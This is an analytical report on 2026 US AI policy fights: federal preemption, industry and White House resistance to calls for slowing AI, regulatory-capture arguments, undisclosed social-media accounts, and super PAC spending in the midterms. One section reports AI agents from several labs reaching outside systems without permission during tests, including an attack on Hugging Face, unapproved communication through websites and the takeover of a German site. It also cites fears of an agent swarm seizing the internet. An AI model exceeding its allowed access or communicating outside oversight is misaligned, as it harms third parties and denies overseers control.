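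A federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws, would give the safety advocates and EPIC most of what they had asked for and the industry very little. A company that obeys the federal law will usually satisfy a weaker state law too, so overriding the weaker laws would barely reduce its compliance work. The stricter state laws, which companies most wanted to avoid, would remain, and any state could pass more.

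The plan also leaves courts to decide whether a state law protects the public more than the federal one. For example, the federal law might require the ten largest developers to report incidents within three days, while a state requires 30 developers to report within a week. The state law would cover more companies but give them longer, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is more protective. A judge might reach one answer by comparing the laws clause by clause and another by comparing them as a whole.

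Cato's Londoño saw an opportunity for light-touch legislation, since Trump could veto any bill Congress passed and his administration disliked regulation. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would go very far. Fiefia said he would reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

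## Who resisted the 2026 calls to slow AI development

In the summer that Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, several laboratories disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside systems without permission during tests. Employees of AI companies, and then chief executives, began to say that development should slow down, or at least that someone should be able to slow it. Since 2023 the opponents of safety rules had mostly argued with academics, nonprofits and state legislators, but now some of the industry's best-known leaders disagreed with them too.

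### The incidents and the calls that followed

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements*. The best known of these incidents was the attack on Hugging Face in July. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten other websites to communicate without approval. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board, and that OpenAI knew for weeks without disclosing it. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system.

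On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, helped to organise it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but that having a plan was better than panicking. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signers wanted the ability to slow development and were not yet asking anyone to use it, a distinction he says many opponents ignored.

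The subject reached a much larger public on 8 September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. The next day OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. OpenAI also wanted models evaluated before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

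Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

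He thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn about the dangers from them. He also did not want to halt training now. Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for anyone else but did not promise to slow down alone, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out.

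### A slower pace and a law are different requests

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's essay within two days. Their support is weaker evidence of their views on legislation than it seems, because someone can want slower development without wanting a law, or support a law that wouldn't slow development.

| | Slower development? | Binding rules? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Wants the means to slow down later | Proposes none |
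| OpenAI (9 September) | Wants to define when developers should slow or stop | Yes, from Congress |
| Amodei (12 September) | Yes, if companies do it together | Yes, at least to require outside evaluators |
| Musk (reply to Amodei) | Agrees, but expects research to continue | Proposes none |

Musk's version of a slowdown is the weakest. He wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test.

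Some critics of the essay wanted more legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race. He criticised the essay as sharply as many opponents of regulation did but, unlike them, would support a safety bill.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said he wanted a federal law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human control, and to provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

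### Who moved towards regulation

OpenAI changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. As late as April 2026, TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'* reports, Lehane was complaining about "Doomers" with a "dark view of humanity". Five months later he was asking Congress for mandatory rules, returning OpenAI to its 2023 position of supporting regulation.

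OpenAI said that a recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider. The incidents must have played a part, and politics may have too. Two days before the November elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies would face harsher treatment from Washington afterwards. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some technology leaders were planning a dramatic change of strategy after the Democrats' victory. The victory can't explain a decision OpenAI made in September, but the company may have anticipated it from polls.

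OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. The bills required little of it as a developer of frontier models. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for independent evaluators but does not oblige any developer to hire one. AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. The other two cover companion chatbots for children and companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI did not name a federal bill that it supported, although it could have backed the FRONTIER Act.

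OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC against state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, sees a contest over who gets to write the rules. Brockman's donations do not necessarily represent OpenAI's position, but *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to the industry, says that Lehane was also involved in setting up the super PAC. In November, Lehane proposed enforceable standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute questioned the proposal because OpenAI had opposed regulation in the past, according to Jolyen (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*.

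The other executives committed to less. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047, so his wish for caution was not new. But his company was fighting California's training-data law in court, which shows that someone who favors caution in general may still oppose a particular law. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and supported Amodei, but his support did not commit Google, which had opposed SB 1047.

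### The resistance

President Trump rejected both the warnings about AI and the calls to slow it down. He posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and said in Ireland that whoever wins AI wins. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

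The New Indian Express column tests this reasoning against a mathematical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a larger prize for the winner leaves fewer conditions under which both players would rationally slow down. Trump and Bessent describe the prize as everything, which leaves almost no room for an agreement. Amodei assumes a different outcome, in which the leader slows and the follower sprints to catch up, and he would prevent it by denying China chips. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Sharing incident evidence with Beijing is therefore more useful than the single sentence on it in Amodei's essay suggests.

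Verification is a harder problem for Amodei. He compared his speed limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference if China let them in, but its first reaction was discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

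Vice President Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and compared the campaign to a possible "Trojan horse", according to Dossier, a newsletter that shares his suspicion of their motives. He had said in Paris in 2025 that restrictions would benefit incumbents, most of which were resisting them at the time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed effective altruism.

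Sacks's and Zuckerberg's arguments apply to the September proposals but predate them. In June, Sacks warned against an "FDA for AI", and OpenAI's later request for evaluations before deployment came fairly close to that. Zuckerberg's essay against concentrated power appeared in August, before Amodei's essay.

The same is true of the open-weights letter that Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Meta signed in July. Dossier overstates its own side's support by counting the signers as part of the resistance to the "doomers". The letter asked for targeted safeguards, OpenAI later joined it, and employees of Meta and Microsoft signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a clearer case of resistance because Dossier reports that he called the warnings "made up". But Nvidia had also formed a coalition with CrowdStrike, Adobe and others in July to build safety and cybersecurity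 tools, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

In November, Londoño of the Cato Institute, a free-market group, still wanted light-touch legislation. Opponents online revived another free-market argument, that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. Amodei replied that safety needs both liability law and new rules.

Trump resisted binding rules and a slower pace of AI development, but his administration did agree with leading companies on a voluntary accord at the end of September. By Amodei's account, this White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

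### How the opposition had changed since 2024

Opposition in 2026 is hard to compare exactly with opposition to SB 1047. California's committees kept a list of who opposed the bill, but there is no such list for an essay, so the evidence for 2026 is mostly posts, speeches and interviews.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Calls of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill | Asked for mandatory national rules |
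| Google | Opposed the bill | Hassabis supported Amodei's essay |
| Meta | Opposed the bill | Zuckerberg defended open models, while senior researchers signed the July letter |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against the bill | Still opposed, and prominent in the online backlash |
| LeCun and Ng | Opposed the bill | Still dismissed the danger of extinction |
| White House | Took no leading part | Led the resistance |
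| Nvidia | Some employees signed the open letter | Huang dismissed the warnings |

OpenAI is the most important absence from the 2026 opposition. In 2024 opponents could point to developers who said they could not accept the bill, but in 2026 two of the leading developers said they wanted rules. Dossier also does not name Pelosi or Lofgren, two prominent Democrats who supported the earlier campaign, among the 2026 opponents.

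Support from the President, the Vice President and the Pentagon made up for some of these losses. Palantir, which sells software to the military, also joined the opposition, rejecting what Dossier calls the "doomsday hypothesis". These allies tied the opposition more closely to one party and one administration. It had lost much of its claim to represent the people who build the most advanced models, although LeCun, Ng and Zuckerberg could still speak from experience.

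### The cartel argument

Dossier accused Amodei of wanting an "AI cartel" in which Anthropic and OpenAI would keep others from following them. Andreessen had used "cartel" in 2023 for companies that the state protects from competition. The word applied more literally by 2026, because Amodei was proposing that competitors agree among themselves to limit the rate of progress.

In June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which exists partly to stop such agreements, might prevent it. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and wanted the government to grant an exemption so that rivals could discuss the matter.

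Whether the leaders would profit depends on who the limit applies to. Suppose one laboratory is 6 points ahead of a rival on some measure of capability, and both normally gain 12 points a year. Limiting only the leader to 6 points a year would let the rival catch up in a year, while limiting everyone to 6 would keep the rival 6 points behind for as long as the limit lasted. Amodei gave his critics some reason to expect a limit on everyone when he wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

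The accusation doesn't fit his other proposals well, because a duty to admit evaluators or report incidents doesn't stop anyone from competing. Dossier predicts that smaller competitors would face "impossibly high compliance costs", but OpenAI asked for duties on a small group of laboratories, not on startups or researchers. Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such exemptions protect them, even in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Their best argument is that costs could reach them through the models they build on.

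Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls talk of slowing the frontier a moat, and his title suggests another worry, that a company might control the people who judge it. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators can publish without its editorial control. Anthropic may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, which is stronger protection than most auditors have. But Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to invite, so a law setting standards of independence would answer the objection better than a promise.

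### Was the evidence for capture stronger than in 2024?

The argument that large companies wanted regulation was stronger in 2026 than in 2024. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI were fighting the bill, so the argument failed almost at once. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly asked for rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that in June Amodei had already called for mandatory outside tests and an agency able to block a model, much as regulators inspect aircraft.

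Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might reassure investors. Common Dreams reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million, while Anthropic almost tripled its own to $3.53 million. This spending shows that the companies cared about the result, but it doesn't show which result they wanted.

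A well-known answer to Trump's question about industries that seek regulation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. But applying that theory here requires showing how the proposed rules would help Anthropic or OpenAI, and a company's request for a rule is not enough to show that.

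Anthropic's detailed requests are hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking easy rules for itself would ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI is harder to clear of this suspicion, since its president was funding a campaign against state laws while Lehane asked for national ones. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would suit OpenAI.

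The companies had also obtained little. Congress did not pass the law OpenAI wanted, and the two OpenAI-endorsed bills that Newsom signed on 9 September concern auditors. The evidence that the companies had a motive to shut out smaller rivals was better than in 2024, but the evidence that safety laws would do so had barely changed. An agreement on the pace of development deserves more suspicion than a testing law, because the companies would help decide how fast their competitors may go.

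### The online backlash and the undisclosed accounts

Each side accused the other of running a paid campaign. Dossier pointed to the millions that Dustin Moskovitz had given to groups concerned about AI risk. Johnston (2026) accepted in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that many safety groups are well funded, but argued that the charge applied equally to their accusers. Johnston is not a neutral observer either, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies.

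He collected more than 10,000 posts on X with the help of AI tools, identified dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. The most vocal accounts had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Alliance for the Future, the White House or the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

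This is good evidence that industry figures amplified the backlash, but weaker evidence that they organised it. Coxon's posts had 173 million views, enough to draw many hostile replies without any planning. Johnston also picked the accounts because they were hostile, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. He names heavy posters with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who considers the safety fears industry hype. Andreessen Horowitz and the White House also posted under their own names, which anyone may do.

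The allegation about undisclosed accounts is more serious. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link several accounts that mocked safety advocates to Leading the Future and to Build American AI, a group tied to it that does not reveal its donors. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its articles of incorporation. It posted generic jokes until October, when it turned to AI around the time the group started campaigning publicly. It argued constantly with "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

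If one organisation ran both accounts, it invented a ridiculous opponent for itself, which is worse than anonymous mockery because it misleads people about what safety advocates are like. The matching dates suggest that one organisation ran both, but payment records or an admission would be much stronger evidence.

A similar suspicion had already arisen in January, during the fight over chip exports. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities between posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. Influencers often copy one another without payment, so similar wording alone doesn't show who, if anyone, paid for the posts. If a company did pay, readers had no way of knowing that the posts were advertisements.

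## Campaign donors and the November 2026 elections

Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), while people who pay for anonymous accounts can stay hidden. The filings for the 2026 congressional elections show which donors were willing to spend heavily to keep AI lightly regulated, and that a handful of people gave most of the money.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

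Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network of committees, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a huge sum, punished candidates who favoured regulation and helped friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who wanted a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Gold (2025) explains in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that this meant federal rules instead of state ones, which was also the purpose of the preemption bills in Congress.

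The main super PAC collects donations and passes money to two affiliates: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third affiliate, Building the Future, came later and supports candidates who favour data centres.

Early reports of the network's funds mixed pledges with payments. In December 2025, before the first substantial filing, Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz with $50 million and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with another $50 million. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of that year, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the FEC, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Some of the difference may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American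 AI, and donors may also have pledged money they had not yet paid.

Andreessen and Horowitz kept their promise, giving $25 million each by the election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Other named donors included Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000.

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the network $25 million. Popular Information had reported twice that amount, and the difference matches a second $25 million donation that he planned but later withdrew. After the election, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that the couple had given $50 million, "primarily to GOP campaigns". That figure seems to cover all their political giving. Only half of it went to Leading the Future, which supports both parties, so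 the rest probably went to Republican committees. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mostly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future, so it would be wrong to count all of it as money against AI rules.

Press reports of the filings name no open-model nonprofits, skeptical academics or civil-liberties groups among the donors, though these allies had given the campaign against SB 1047 much of its credibility. The nonprofits' absence means little, because federal tax law forbids charities such as EFF to support or oppose candidates. Professors may donate, but few could have given enough to matter beside gifts of $25 million.

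### Divisions among the people with money

Meta funded its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. Gold reports that it also supported both parties and aimed partly to counter state regulation. With its own committee, Meta could choose its races without consulting the president of OpenAI, a competitor.

The White House objected to Leading the Future because the group planned to help Democrats. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Chuck Schumer. In October 2025 a person familiar with Trump's thinking called this "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information. David Sacks backed a different group, Innovation Council Action, which was tied to Trump's programme. The donors broadly agreed about state AI laws but disagreed about whether to work only with Republicans. Leading the Future had a practical reason to work with both parties, since a federal law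 overriding state laws would need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

Its first large campaign was against Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. An advertisement claimed that his law would "crush innovation" and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information called the second claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

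Think Big spent more than $8 million against Bores, while Public First, the network that supports safety rules, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. It was the industry's best-known victory of the year and kept an author of a safety law out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

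Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. In September the press reported that Brockman had withdrawn the second $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested against his donations. In October a spokesman for Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said that Conway regretted donating. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Conway would not give again and had started a separate effort to repair Silicon Valley's relations with Democrats.

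Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, conclude that the network had courted donors from both parties and then alienated them with partisan moves. That explanation fits Conway's withdrawal well, but Brockman's case is different because his employees objected to his paying for any campaign against AI regulation. Neither withdrawal left the network short of money, as it still had more than $20 million in October.

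### The committees on the other side

Public First also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Such a gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for a group's other work leaves more of its remaining money for them.

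Two newer committees spent less and were more hostile to the industry. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, opposed candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, led by people close to the Democratic Party, attacked Republicans over AI in close races. Leading the Future's opponents therefore had different motives, much as SB 1047's opponents had.

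### How much each side spent

The clearest measure is independent expenditures, meaning money spent on advertising and other efforts to elect or defeat a named candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Gage, using a tracker of FEC reports, puts these at $27.9 million for the industry's committees and $44.4 million for those favouring regulation, as of 6 November.

Money that moves between committees is easy to count twice. If Leading the Future gives Think Big $8 million and Think Big spends it on advertisements, only $8 million has been spent on advertising, not $16 million. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco. That transfer became campaign spending only when the committee used it.

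The estimate of $27.9 million for the industry looks too low. Three weeks earlier, Hashim and Irwin had put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million, and a running total should not fall. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, summarising TechCrunch, gives $27.38 million for the network's spending on primaries alone. Two other counts were higher: one by CNBC, based on filings as of 20 October and reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and one in a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit.

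| Count | Industry side | Pro-regulation side | How far ahead the second was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage, independent expenditures to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | 59% |
| UA.News, filings as of 20 October | About $34 million | $39 million | 15% |
| NDTV Profit, whole campaign | At least $54 million | $63 million | 17% |

The figures in the last row cover only Leading the Future and Public First, and the $63 million is Public First's own number. They may include spending that the other counts leave out, such as on state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The pro-regulation side spent more by every count, but the gap may be much smaller than in Gage's figures.

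Both sides were small beside other donors. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Who won

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it mostly chose safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

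The closer races went by party. This table lists the general-election candidates whose results Gage singles out.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost, and Pete Ricketts won |

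A candidate's party predicted the result better than the network backing them did. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, while Public First's candidates won five of nine races and Leading the Future's won one of four. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks had backed opposing candidates in the primaries, Leading the Future's Democrat, Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Singer. Voters' preference for a Democrat could explain that result even if they didn't know either man's views on AI.

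Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed a perfect record because all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent about $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting his opponent. This may have helped defeat him, but one race with many local issues is weak evidence.

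### Did voters reject the industry?

Miller and colleagues call the result a "repudiation" of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, and they have some good evidence. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost her Senate seat there to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The industry's committees had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said the promise to "beat China", the main federal argument against safety rules, had failed in places where the party needed it.

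But most of the year's other big spenders lost too. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the Republicans' Senate Leadership Fund spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. Democrats won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, and by the day after the election they held at least 54 seats in the Senate and 228 in the House, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and this president was unpopular. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) describes a survey of voters in all 50 states, which suggests that inflation, corruption and Trump himself were the main causes of the Republicans' defeat.

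Building the Future began supporting Graham in the final weeks of the race, when she already seemed likely to lose. Her defeat therefore doesn't show whether AI money hurt her, helped a little or had no effect.

Adam Kovacevich, founder of Chamber of Progress, argues that technology was a minor issue. According to Blaze Media (2026), he cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres ranked 19th among voters' issues. He also says that Democrats running for governor who had not supported bans on data centres did better than those who had, and that nearly all "pro-innovation" Democrats won.

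The survey is Kovacevich's best evidence, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) supports it. Pew found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked eleventh out of 16 issues. His other two points are weaker. Most Democrats in close races won that year, whatever they thought about technology, and Kovacevich himself decided who counted as pro-innovation. The candidates for governor ran in different states, and a ban on data centres may have been more popular in some than in others.

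The exit poll and the rankings can both be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about prices, democracy and health care. But an issue has to change somebody's vote to change a result, and Pew Research Center found that AI mattered more to people who already preferred Democrats. Among them, 54% called it very important, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

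Local votes on data centres are better evidence of anger at the industry, because the questions carry no party label. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or dealt with zoning. Still, majorities in both parties opposed a data centre in their own community in a Quinnipiac poll, with 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats against, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The pollster attributed this to worries about noise, energy and the environment, which safety tests on frontier models would not relieve.

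In polls about regulation itself, majorities also opposed Leading the Future's position. Nearly three-quarters of the voters Quinnipiac surveyed said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. CNBC found that 52% wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% did not. Respondents did not have to weigh these preferences against other priorities, so the answers show what voters would like but not how much they would give up for it.

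The Democratic wave therefore better explains most of the congressional results, and local anger better explains the votes on data centres. But the industry's strategy could fail even if voters had not rejected the industry. Leading the Future wanted politicians to fear its money, and after November they had more reason to worry about being associated with the group.

### What the donors could still expect

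Many of the candidates Leading the Future helped had never promised to oppose safety rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, said that AI "could also destroy our kids" and asked for federal guardrails. Donalds, who won in Florida, endorsed state AI regulation. The network also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

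Donors with allies in the Senate can still protect themselves, because most bills need 60 votes there and 41 senators can block them. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed this out after the election and advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. The network had just over $20 million left and said it would campaign again in 2028.
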